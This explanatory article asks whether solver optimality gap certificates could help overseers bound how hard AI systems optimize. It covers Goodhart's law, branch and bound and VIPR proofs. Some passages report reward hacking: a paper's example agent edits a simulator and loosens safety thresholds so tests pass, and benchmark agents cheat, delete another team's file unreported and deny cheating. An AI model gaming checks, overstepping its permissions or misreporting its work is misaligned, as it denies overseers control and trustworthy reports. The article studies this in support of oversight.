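# Optimality Gap Certificates as a Way to Bound AI Optimization Pressure

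## Optimization, proxies and the overseer's two questions

An optimality gap certificate is a proof that a given solution to an optimization problem is within a certain distance of the best possible one. Planners use such bounds to decide when a computer has searched long enough for a good delivery schedule or factory plan. People who oversee AI systems have a seemingly related problem. They want to know how strongly a system has pushed toward high values of the goal its developers gave it, because a system that pushes hard on a badly stated goal can do damage. This push is called optimization pressure. Whether the planners' bounds could help measure it is an open question, and stating the question clearly requires some terms from both fields.

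### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s a doctor told George Dantzig to lose weight. Dantzig had invented the simplex algorithm, which solves a large class of optimization problems, and he decided to use an IBM 701 computer to choose his meals. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, retells the story from Dantzig's 1990 essay.

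An optimization problem has an objective, the function the optimizer tries to maximize, and constraints, the conditions every acceptable answer must meet. Dantzig's constraints were a limit of 1,500 calories a day and a list of nutritional requirements. A feasible solution satisfies all the constraints. In Dantzig's problem, any menu that stays within the calorie limit and supplies the nutrients is feasible, even if it is unappetizing. The optimum is the highest value of the objective that any feasible solution reaches.

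Dantzig wanted to feel full. A computer cannot maximize a feeling, so he replaced it with a number, the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. That number is a proxy, the objective actually optimized in place of the true objective that people care about. It seems a sensible choice for ordinary meals.

Using data on more than 500 foods, the computer returned a menu that Dantzig's wife Anne found "a bit weird but conceivable", except that it also included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted toward feeling full. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water, spat it out, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to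 eat too much of it. Dantzig limited the cubes to three. The computer then prescribed two pounds of bran a day and, after bran was limited, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then took a few good ideas from the computer's menus and wrote a diet herself, on which Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

The arithmetic was correct throughout, but the problem was stated badly, and the doctor's reply explains why this kept happening. The requirements left out a limit on salt because nobody who eats normally comes near one, but the simplex algorithm doesn't restrict menus to what people normally eat. Modern textbook versions address this. The NEOS Guide's teaching page *The Diet Problem*, for example, sets a maximum as well as a minimum for each nutrient, although adding a maximum only fixes a flaw that somebody has noticed.

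### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants learn to make the balance sheet show the highest reserves the law allows, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is stable. In work on AI, Goodhart's law means the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective when a system optimizes the proxy hard.

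*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, taken from the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and two of them bear directly on how hard a system optimizes. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a fairly good team, though probably not the best one. Extremal Goodhart is worse, because optimization pushes the result outside the range in which the correlation existed, as with the bouillon cubes. It is also harder to foresee, because the change in behavior is sharp and tests on typical cases don't reveal it in advance.

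Even a proxy that is right on average causes problems when an agent searches widely. In Arbital's example, an agent chooses among ten actions by their estimated value. Five are really worth $10 each, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates scatter around that loss with a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the five noisy estimates averages about $96, against about $12 for the highest of the five precise ones, and the agent picks a losing action roughly nine times in ten. Searching more widely makes this worse. The highest of five noisy estimates overshoots the true value by about $116 on average, the highest of 50 by about $225, and the highest of 500 by about $304. None of this requires ill will from the agent. *A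 Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the research on AI the same way: the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, and it is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

The law has exceptions, such as when proxy and true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. Choosing the highest proxy value is then still the best way to get a high true value. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, though later work has made some progress. Majka and El-Mhamdi note in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) that the law's effect depends a good deal on the tails, meaning how common very large errors in the proxy are compared with very large values of the goal.

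### Why an overseer might want a limit

An overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check what an AI system does, could respond to all this by improving the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue formally that this alone may not be enough. In their model, a designer has a true reward function that is too complex to write down, and an agent maximizes a proxy that carries only limited information about it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts with no knowledge at all, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Incompetent agents are safe in this model because they lack the skill to cause a catastrophe.

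Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent taking random actions would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted.

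The conditions of the proof are severe. In the basic version, knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other; an extension allows perfect generalization within a cluster of similar outcomes and none between clusters. Real preferences are surely more regular than that. The second half of the argument matters more to an overseer anyway. Marklund and colleagues weaken the agent by making it choose a probability distribution P over policies (a policy is a complete plan of behavior) that maximizes

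λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is a default distribution over policies that need no knowledge of the world, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far P departs from it. The agent stays near the default when λ is close to zero and approaches all-out maximization as λ grows, so the paper interprets λ as optimization pressure. The paper then proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, which states that if some default policies can turn out better than others, then however little information the designer conveys, there is some proxy and some positive λ with which the agent beats the default.

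This result shows that a right λ exists but not how to find it, and outside the model an overseer usually can't measure λ directly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that developers need a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will break down. In either case, overseers will find it hard to enforce a limit they can't measure.

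### Mild optimization

Such a limit aims at mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing toward its extreme values. The standard example comes from GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on a site for discussing AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink does so and stops. A system that optimizes as hard as it can might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars to improve its score at the twentieth decimal place.

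A modest goal is not enough to limit how hard an AI optimizes. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. Because the world is uncertain, the AI can always gain a little by using more resources to make success more likely, for example by raising its probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. Suppose instead that the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This rule permits mild plans, but it also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme, and it permits handing the job to a second AI that maximizes without restraint.

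Keeping side effects low is a separate aim from mildness and does not replace it. A system that reduces its measured side effects as far as it can is optimizing hard on that measure, and will tend to exploit any flaw in it. Mildness can fail in a similar way, since, as Arbital points out, an imperfect definition of mild optimization may contain a loophole that allows a lot of optimization.

A minimum score therefore does not limit how high the score can go. To check that a system optimized mildly, an overseer needs evidence of how much higher the score could have gone or how much work went into raising it.

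### What cheating rates measure

There is plenty of evidence that present AI agents exploit flawed objectives. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a defect in the scoring without doing the task. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

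The scenarios are ordinary jobs. In one scenario from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The individual rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size is still too small to explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates in the table.

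These figures show that the problem is real and that models differ greatly, but they are a poor measure of optimization pressure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time in the institute's own cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI's researchers attribute much of the variation to how developers train each model. A low rate may therefore mean that a model has learned to leave loopholes alone, while it searches as hard as any other. Asking the models did not help much either, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

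### Two questions

An overseer who wants to know about pressure can ask two things about a piece of work by an AI system:

1. How hard did the system search?
2. How close to extremal is its output?

"Extremal" here means at or very near the highest value of the objective that any feasible output reaches. The answer to one of the overseer's questions does not determine the answer to the other, as an older diet problem shows. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy for a year, choosing among 77 foods to meet nine nutritional requirements. Minimizing cost is the same as maximizing the money left over. No direct method existed, so Stigler worked by trial and elimination. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators solved the problem exactly, as a test of Dantzig's algorithm. They took about 120 man-days and found a yearly cost of $39.69.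 Stigler's diet cost only 24 cents more, or about 0.6%, so the additional labor barely improved the answer. On a difficult problem, a long search can also end far below the optimum.

Stigler could not have known that he was within 24 cents of the optimum. Modern solvers do provide this kind of information for mixed-integer programs, which are optimization problems where some quantities, such as a number of trucks, must be whole numbers. As it runs, a solver keeps the best solution found so far and a proven ceiling on the value of every feasible solution. It reports the difference between them as a percentage, called the reported gap. Some solvers also write a certificate, a record that lets someone check a claim without trusting or rerunning the program that made it.

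An optimality gap certificate gives an overseer a proven bound on how far an output is from the best possible one, without requiring trust in the system that produced it. But planners want that distance to be small, while an overseer worried about Goodhart's law may want assurance that it is large, which a bound designed for planners may not provide. The gap also concerns only the objective the solver received, so a solver could have certified Dantzig's vinegar menu as optimal, with a gap of zero.

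Nobody seems to have published a scheme that uses solver gaps to oversee AI systems in this way. Its parts come from largely separate literatures. Operations research has the solvers and their certificates, theoretical computer science has guarantees on how close an algorithm must come to the optimum, and alignment research has Goodhart's law and mild optimization. Each part has its own supporting evidence, but the steps that connect them are inferences, and the case for such certificates depends on how sound those inferences are.

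## How a solver computes an optimality gap and when it stops

A solver narrows its reported gap by finding better solutions and by proving tighter upper bounds on the optimal value. These tasks use different techniques and often finish at very different times, so the gap can be a poor guide to how good the solution is.

### Mixed-integer programs and their relaxations

A mixed-integer program asks for values of the variables x₁, …, xₙ that maximize a linear objective

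c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

while satisfying a list of linear constraints and keeping some of the variables at whole numbers. The definition in Hendel (2014), *Empirical Analysis of Solving Phases in Mixed Integer Programming*, minimizes a cost instead, but reversing the signs of the coefficients turns one form into the other. Without the whole-number requirement the problem is a linear program, like Dantzig's diet, and there are algorithms that solve every linear program in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for mixed-integer programs. They are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would also be a fast method for a huge class of other difficult problems.

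Solvers begin with a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints dropped. The linear relaxation drops the whole-number requirement. Every feasible solution of the original problem is still feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is at least as high as the original's. That optimum is the solver's first proven ceiling, or dual bound.

A small knapsack problem shows how this works. There are four items, and the aim is to pack the most valuable selection whose total weight is at most 10.

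| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 6 | 2.17 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2.00 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |

Each item has a variable that equals 1 if the item is packed and 0 if it isn't. The relaxation also allows any fraction in between. With a single weight limit, the best fractional packing takes items in descending order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full. Here, that packing contains all of A and four-fifths of B, and is worth 13 + 8 = 21. The original problem doesn't allow splitting B, but the calculation proves that no packing of whole items is worth more than 21.

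### Branch and bound

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the standard way of getting from this ceiling to an exact answer in 1960. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller subproblems, or nodes, and repeats five steps until none remain open:

1. Relax: take an open subproblem (at the start, the whole problem) and solve its linear relaxation.
2. Bound: record the relaxation's optimum as the ceiling for that subproblem.
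3. Update the incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far. A new one can come from a relaxation whose solution happens to be whole, or from a heuristic, a quick method without a guarantee. The incumbent's value is the primal bound.
4. Prune: discard the subproblem if it has no feasible solution, or if its ceiling is no higher than the incumbent's value.
5. Branch: otherwise, choose a variable that should be whole but has a fractional value, say 2.6, and create one subproblem where it is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3.

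Branching removes the fractional solution from both halves, and every feasible solution of the original problem is in exactly one of them.

In the knapsack example, the ceiling for the whole problem is 21. A greedy heuristic goes down the list and packs each item that still fits. It takes A, skips B, takes C, and has no room left for D. The incumbent is A and C, worth 20, so the reported gap is (21 − 20) / 20 = 5%.

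B is the only fractional item, so the solver branches on it. If B stays out, the relaxation packs A and C, which fill the knapsack exactly and are worth 20. This solution has no fractional items, so 20 is the true optimum for that branch. If B goes in, it leaves room for five-sixths of A, and the upper bound is 10 + 10.83 = 20.83. Every item's value is a whole number, so a packing worth more than 20 must be worth at least 21. Neither branch can contain one, so the solver has proved that 20 is optimal.

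Without the rounding argument, the solver would have to branch once more, on A. A and B together weigh 11, which is over the limit. With B in and A out, the best fractional packing is B, C and half of D, worth 18.5, which is below the incumbent. The solver can then prune both subproblems and reach the same conclusion after five relaxations instead of three. Four items allow only 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand, but fifty items allow more than 10¹⁵, and a solver can handle a problem of that size only if it prunes nearly all of them in large groups.

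*Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (2020) treats a completed run as a proof of optimality whose size equals the number of iterations. It also notes that a run with a different stopping rule still proves an upper bound on the objective. This is because the highest ceiling among the open subproblems, or the incumbent's value if that is higher, holds for the whole problem. If the solver had stopped just after branching on B, and had not rounded, its dual bound would have been 20.83 and its reported gap 4.2%.

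Modern solvers add a lot to this scheme. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) divides a run into presolve, which shrinks and reformulates the problem; the root, where the solver works on the first relaxation; and the tree, where it branches. Much of the work at the root is adding cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. In the knapsack example, A and B are too heavy to go in together, so the solver can require their two variables to add up to at most 1. This constraint lowers the relaxation's optimum from 21 to 20, which proves the greedy packing optimal without branching.

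The reported gap is 5% without the cut and zero with it, although the packing is the same. The size of a gap depends partly on how good the solver is at proving tight ceilings. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* cites an extreme case in which every algorithm that uses only cuts from a certain standard family converges to a value 12.5% above the optimum, however long it runs. Cuts from that family can prove any ceiling above the optimum in a finite number of steps, but these algorithms never find the proofs for ceilings less than 12.5% above it.

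### Gap, tolerance and true shortfall

Gurobi, the company behind one of the leading commercial solvers, defines the gap as

reported gap = |dual bound − incumbent's value| / |incumbent's value|.

The solver stops when the gap falls below a tolerance chosen by the user. Gurobi's *MIPGap* manual page for version 11 gives a default of 0.0001, or 0.01%, though the current version is 14.0, according to Gurobi's *What's New*. Energy Exemplar, which makes software for modeling energy markets, also uses 0.0001, and warns in its documentation that the gap "is not a measure of optimality".

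The knapsack example supports the warning. With a tolerance of 10%, the solver stops at the root, reports a gap of 5%, and returns A and C, the exact optimum. With the default tolerance, it branches, lowers the upper bound to 20, and returns the same packing.

The distance between the dual bound and the incumbent has two parts:

dual bound − incumbent = (dual bound − optimum) + (optimum − incumbent).

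The last term is the true shortfall, how far the incumbent is below the real optimum. It can never exceed the whole distance, but the solver usually can't determine how much of the distance it makes up. In the knapsack example, the true shortfall is 0 and the whole distance comes from the loose ceiling. Suppose we add a fifth item, E, worth 8 and weighing 4. E has the same value per unit of weight as B, so the relaxation's optimum is still 21. If the solver's heuristic found A and C, it would again report a value of 20, a ceiling of 21 and a gap of 5%. But A and E now fit together and are worth 21, so the true shortfall is 1. A user who sees only the three reported numbers can't tell the two cases apart.

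Gurobi explains in its support pages that the solver sometimes finds the global optimum early, while the gap is still, for example, 40% against a tolerance of 0.01%, and spends the rest of the run lowering the dual bound to the optimal value. So a solution with a 40% gap may already be as extreme as the problem allows. Gurobi says this to reassure customers who worry that a positive tolerance makes them miss a better solution. Gurobi guarantees them an ε-optimal solution, meaning that no feasible solution is better by more than the tolerance ε, measured relative to the objective.

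Gurobi also advises against a tolerance of exactly zero, because closing the last bit of the gap takes a lot of time for little improvement and because computers calculate with limited precision. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly all solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they cannot guarantee that accumulated rounding errors don't invalidate their results. In ordinary use, a "proven" ceiling is therefore proven only up to rounding error. SCIP, an open-source solver, has offered an exact mode since version 10.0 and can write out a proof of its bounds for other programs to check.

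### Why gaps differ between solvers and can rise

Two solvers with the same incumbent and dual bound may report different gaps because they divide the difference by different numbers. If the incumbent's value is 10 and the dual bound is 15, dividing by the incumbent's value gives a gap of 50%, while dividing by the dual bound gives 33%. According to *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024), SCIP divides by whichever of the two has the smaller absolute value, and reports an infinite gap if their signs differ. In *Learning optimal objective values for MILP*, Scavuzzo, Aardal and Yorke-Smith (2024) say they follow SCIP, but they divide by the larger absolute value and set the gap to 100% when the signs differ.

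A more serious difficulty is that the gap depends on where the objective has its zero. Adding a constant to every solution's value changes the gap's denominator, but not which solution is best or the distance between incumbent and ceiling. The table below shows the gap as a solver finds three knapsack packings in turn while the ceiling stays at 21. It covers the original problem, a version with a fixed fee of 18 for using the knapsack, and a version with a fixed bonus of 1,000 for using it.

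| Incumbent | Value | Distance to ceiling | Original gap | Gap with fee of 18 | Gap with bonus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 8 | 62% | 160% | 0.79% |
| B and C | 17 | 4 | 24% | 400% | 0.39% |
| A and C | 20 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 0.10% |

With the fee, the first incumbent is worth −5 and the next −1, while the dual bound is 3. The distance to the bound halves from 8 to 4, but the gap rises from 160% to 400% because the denominator, the incumbent's absolute value, falls from 5 to 1. According to Gurobi's manual, the gap falls steadily as long as both bounds have the same sign, but it may rise after a new incumbent if the signs are opposite. Gurobi defines the gap as infinite when the incumbent is worth exactly zero and the dual bound is not.

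The bonus causes the opposite problem. A solver with a tolerance of 1% would stop with only item A in the knapsack, worth 13 when 20 is possible, and report a gap of 0.79%. The report would be correct, since the true shortfall of 7 is less than 1% of 1,013. But whoever writes the objective can make a gap look large or small without changing the search.

Reporting the distance itself avoids this problem. The distance never rises, because the solver replaces an incumbent only with a better one and a ceiling only with a lower one. Gurobi's *MIPGapAbs* parameter stops the solver when the distance falls below a threshold. The default threshold, 10⁻¹⁰, is so small that it rarely matters unless a user raises it. An absolute distance still depends on the objective's units, so a threshold of 1 is one dollar if the objective is in dollars but a million dollars if it is in millions of dollars.

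### Stopping for other reasons

Many runs end before the gap reaches the tolerance. Users can limit the running time, the number of nodes or the number of solutions found. Some solvers also accept a limit on work, which is a count of computation. Unlike a time limit, a work limit stops the same run at the same point each time it is repeated. Users can also have the solver stop once the incumbent reaches a target value. None of these rules guarantees a particular gap, and the solver reports whatever gap remains.

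Stopping after a fixed number of solutions is a crude rule. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, tried it with Gurobi on facility location problems, where the goal is to choose which sites to open to serve customers at the lowest cost. Costs averaged 188% above the optimum when the solver stopped at the first solution, and 13% above when it stopped after three.

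Time limits are more common. The October 2026 results in GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) show how often a time limit ends a run without a proof. GAMS, which sells optimization software, gave each solver ten minutes on each of 233 standard test problems, all known to have solutions.

| Solver | Found a feasible solution | Proved a solution optimal |
|---|---|---|
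| SCIP 10.1.0 | 207 | 82 |
| HiGHS 1.15.1 | 217 | 128 |
| cuOpt 26.10 | 232 | 86 |
| Best of three commercial solvers | 232 | 212 |

The last row combines the best results of COPT 8.0.7, CPLEX 22.2 and Xpress 9.9.1, whose licenses restrict the publication of individual scores. Each of the three may have done worse than the combined result. GAMS ran each solver only once per problem, with default settings.

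cuOpt, which runs partly on a graphics processor, illustrates how separate finding and proving are. GAMS also measured the relative distance between each solver's incumbent and the known optimum, averaged over the ten minutes, with a penalty value of 2 for any time without a solution. On this scale cuOpt scored 0.067 and HiGHS 0.305, so cuOpt had good solutions in hand much sooner. Yet it proved optimality on 42 fewer problems. For 146 of the 233 problems, cuOpt finished with a feasible solution and an open gap.

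### How much of a run comes after the optimum

*The Three Phases of MIP Solving* (Berthold, Hendel and Koch, 2016) divides a solver's run into finding a feasible solution, improving the incumbent and proving optimality. The proof phase begins when the solver finds an optimal solution, but nobody can identify that moment until the run is over, so researchers measure the phases afterward, when they know the optimum.

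Clarke and Stellato did so for Gurobi 12 on six families of minimization problems. The shortfall in the last column is therefore the percentage by which the returned solution's objective value exceeds the minimum. All figures are averages.

| Problem family | Optimum found after | Run ended after | Reported gap on finding the optimum | True shortfall with 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 6.8 s | 15.6 s | 0.1% | 6.4% |
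| Generalized independent set | 19.0 s | 37.0 s | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Maximum independent set | 10.8 s | 221.0 s | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Freight network design | 61.4 s | 245.2 s | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Minimum vertex cover | 9.7 s | 126.7 s | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Power line switching | 84.2 s | 431.8 s | 4.1% | 2.6% |

By these averages, the solver spent about half its time after finding the optimum on generalized independent set problems, and about 95% on maximum independent set problems. (Both involve choosing a good set of points in a network. The maximum version allows no two linked points, while the generalized version allows some linked pairs for a penalty.) These percentages are rough because the times for finding the optimum come from training instances, the times for the whole run apparently come from test instances, and individual runs varied widely. The settings probably also exaggerate the proof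 phase, because Clarke and Stellato switched off presolve, limited the solver to one processor thread, and chose a mode that favors finding solutions over proving them optimal.

The last two columns show that meeting a tolerance reveals little about the true shortfall. On generalized independent set problems, the gap was still about 20% when the solver found the optimum, so a solver with a 10% tolerance kept running well past that point and returned almost exact answers. On facility location problems, the bound was tight from early on. The gap fell below 10% in about a third of a second, and the solver stopped with solutions that cost 6.4% more than the optimum. An overseer who knew only that both runs had met a 10% tolerance could not tell which had the larger shortfall.

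Scavuzzo and colleagues found a similar spread with SCIP 8.0. They sampled runs at random points after the first 100 nodes and checked whether the incumbent was already optimal. It was optimal in 89% of the samples for set covering, which asks for the lowest-cost collection of sets that includes every item on a list. The figure was 64% for combinatorial auctions, where bidders make offers for bundles of goods, and 41% for generalized independent sets. In set covering, SCIP often had the optimum before it started to branch. How long the proof takes compared with the search depends mostly on the type of problem, so an overseer can't apply a figure from one type to another.

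Knowing that the incumbent is optimal saves little of the work of proving it. In Hendel's experiments, SCIP received the optimal values in advance so that it could switch to settings suited to proving optimality as soon as it found an optimal solution. Together with special settings for the other phases, this reduced solving time on a set of difficult problems by at most 11%.

### Stopping on a prediction

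If so much of a run goes into the proof, a user who doesn't need one might save most of the time by predicting when the incumbent is good enough. Hendel tested three early rules for this, including one that compares the incumbent with SCIP's estimates of the solutions the open subproblems might still contain, and all three tended to indicate optimality too early. Scavuzzo and colleagues did better with classifiers trained on data from the search, but their best one still misclassified 16% of samples for auction problems and 23% for generalized independent set problems.

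Clarke and Stellato added a statistical guarantee. They trained a neural network to estimate the true shortfall from the current bounds, the elapsed time and the number of nodes. The solver stops when this estimate first drops below a threshold. The estimate alone proves nothing, so they used conformal prediction to set the threshold. For most families, they took 100 further instances with known optima and looked for the highest threshold that would have left a solution within 0.1% of the optimum on at least 96 of them. A new instance from the same distribution then meets the 0.1% target with a probability of at least 96/101, or just over 95%.

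This cut Gurobi's solving time by 66% to 95% on five of the six families, and by 8% on generalized independent sets, where the solver closed the gap relatively soon after finding a good solution. At least 96% of the test instances met the target on every family except minimum vertex cover, where only 88% did. This is consistent with the theorem, whose 95% is an average over all possible calibration sets.

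The guarantee applies to the procedure over many instances. For any single output, the only proven limit on the shortfall is still the solver's own gap, which may still be large when the solver stops. The guarantee also weakens if new problems differ from the old ones. Clarke and Stellato prove that the probability of success falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. The method also works only on problems that ordinary solvers can already solve to optimality, because the network must learn from instances with known optima, 800 for each family.

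## Certificates that a third party can check

A reported gap combines an incumbent's value with a dual bound, and the two need different kinds of evidence. In the four-item knapsack example, the solver returned A and C, worth 20. Anyone can confirm that this packing is feasible by adding the two weights (6 + 4 = 10, exactly the limit), and can confirm its worth by adding the two values. The dual bound is a statement about every packing, including those the solver never looked at, so no single packing can confirm it and it needs a proof. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) write in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* that checking feasibility is easy, while verifying optimality means checking many nodes of the search tree without using the solver.

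### How multipliers prove a ceiling

For linear programs the proof is short. Suppose the problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where each row of A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. Choose a multiplier of at least zero for each constraint, multiply each constraint by its multiplier, and add them all up. If y is the list of multipliers, every feasible x satisfies the resulting inequality, (yᵀA)x ≤ yᵀb. Now suppose that every variable's coefficient in this sum is at least as large as its coefficient in the objective. Because no variable is negative,

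cᵀx ≤ (yᵀA)x ≤ yᵀb.

So yᵀb is a ceiling on the value of every feasible solution. This result is weak duality.

In the knapsack example, the weight limit is 6A + 5B + 4C + 2D ≤ 10, and each variable is at most 1. Multiply the weight limit by 2, the constraint A ≤ 1 by 1, and the other constraints by 0. The sum is

13A + 10B + 8C + 4D ≤ 21.

No coefficient in the objective, 13A + 10B + 7C + 3D, is larger than the corresponding one in the combined inequality, so no packing is worth more than 21. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a complete certificate for the ceiling that the solver obtained from its first relaxation, regardless of where they came from. Poorly chosen multipliers that pass the test still prove a valid ceiling, but a weaker one. For example, multiplying the weight limit by 13/6 and ignoring the other constraints proves a ceiling of 21.67.

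Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017) note in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* that whenever a linear program has an optimal solution, duality theory guarantees multipliers that prove its exact value. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed to check such multipliers grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers involved.

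Multipliers alone cannot prove an upper bound below 21 on the knapsack's value, because the fractional packing worth 21 satisfies every constraint they use. A proof that 20 is the maximum has to use the fact that items cannot be split.

### The VIPR format

Cheung and his coauthors designed a file format for such proofs and named it VIPR, after the title of their paper. A VIPR file contains the problem in exact fractions, any solutions found, the claimed bounds on the optimum, and a list of derived inequalities with a reason for each. The main reasons are:

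- Linear combination: the inequality follows from earlier ones through multipliers, as above.
- Rounding: if an inequality contains only whole-number variables with whole-number coefficients, its left side is a whole number. A limit of 20.83 on the left side is then really a limit of 20.
- Case splitting: the file introduces two assumptions that between them cover every whole-number solution, such as B ≤ 0 and B ≥ 1. If the same inequality follows from each, it holds without either.

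These are enough to write out the branch-and-bound proof for the knapsack. In this table, "value" means 13A + 10B + 7C + 3D.

| Line | Derived inequality | Reason | Depends on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B ≤ 0 | Assumption | B ≤ 0 |
| 2 | value ≤ 20 | 1.5 × weight limit + 4 × (A ≤ 1) + 2.5 × line 1 + 1 × (C ≤ 1) | B ≤ 0 |
| 3 | B ≥ 1 | Assumption | B ≥ 1 |
| 4 | value ≤ 20.83 | 13/6 × weight limit − 5/6 × line 3 − 5/3 × (C ≥ 0) − 4/3 × (D ≥ 0) | B ≥ 1 |
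| 5 | value ≤ 20 | Line 4, rounded down | B ≥ 1 |
| 6 | value ≤ 20 | Lines 2 and 5 cover both cases | None |

(The exact figure in line 4 is 125/6.) A checker reads the list from top to bottom, redoes the arithmetic and keeps track of which assumptions each line depends on. It accepts the ceiling only if the last line depends on none. The check doesn't involve search trees, cutting planes or heuristics. Cheung's group wanted the format to be simple enough for other researchers to write their own checkers without being experts on solvers.

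A VIPR file can also certify a gap that is still open. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines when a certificate is valid and proves that the optimum, if one exists, then lies between the two claimed bounds, which need not be equal. For the knapsack, a file that contains the packing A and C and the multipliers 2 and 1 certifies that the optimum is between 20 and 21, which is the 5% gap from the first relaxation.

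### Why the length of a proof depends on its rules

The knapsack ceiling of 20 has a proof that takes three lines instead of six and doesn't split into cases. Adding one-sixth of the weight limit to one-sixth of B ≤ 1 gives A + B ≤ 11/6, once we drop C and D, which cannot be negative. Rounding down gives A + B ≤ 1, the cutting plane that settled this problem at the root. A linear combination of this cut and the original constraints then shows that the value is at most 20.

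In an example by the mathematician Robert Jeroslow, the difference is enormous. The only constraint is

2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2xₙ = n,

where n is odd and every variable is 0 or 1. The left side is even and the right side is odd, so there is no solution. Proving that a problem has no solution is the extreme case of proving a ceiling, since every ceiling then holds.

Suppose a solver may branch on only one variable at a time. It fixes some variables at 0 and others at 1, and solves the relaxation for the rest. As long as it has fixed at most (n − 1)/2 variables, the remaining ones can still take fractional values that satisfy the equation, so the relaxation stays feasible. The solver also never finds an incumbent, so it cannot prune anything. According to *U-Examples* (2026), it must process at least 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 nodes. For n = 101, that is more than two quadrillion.

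With rounding, the proof takes three lines for any n:

1. Halve the equation to get x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ n/2.
2. Round down to get x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ (n − 1)/2.
3. Double this to get 2x₁ + … + 2xₙ ≤ n − 1, and subtract it from the original equation, which leaves the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

Branching works just as well if the solver can branch on the sum of all the variables. The sum is either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and each case immediately contradicts the equation, so the tree has three nodes. VIPR allows both this kind of branching and rounding.

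A long certificate may therefore reflect a solver's limited choice of rules more than the difficulty of the problem. But adding rules doesn't always shorten the certificate. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) presents problems whose proofs remain very long even when the solver can branch on any whole-number combination of variables. The result also covers proofs that use rounding.

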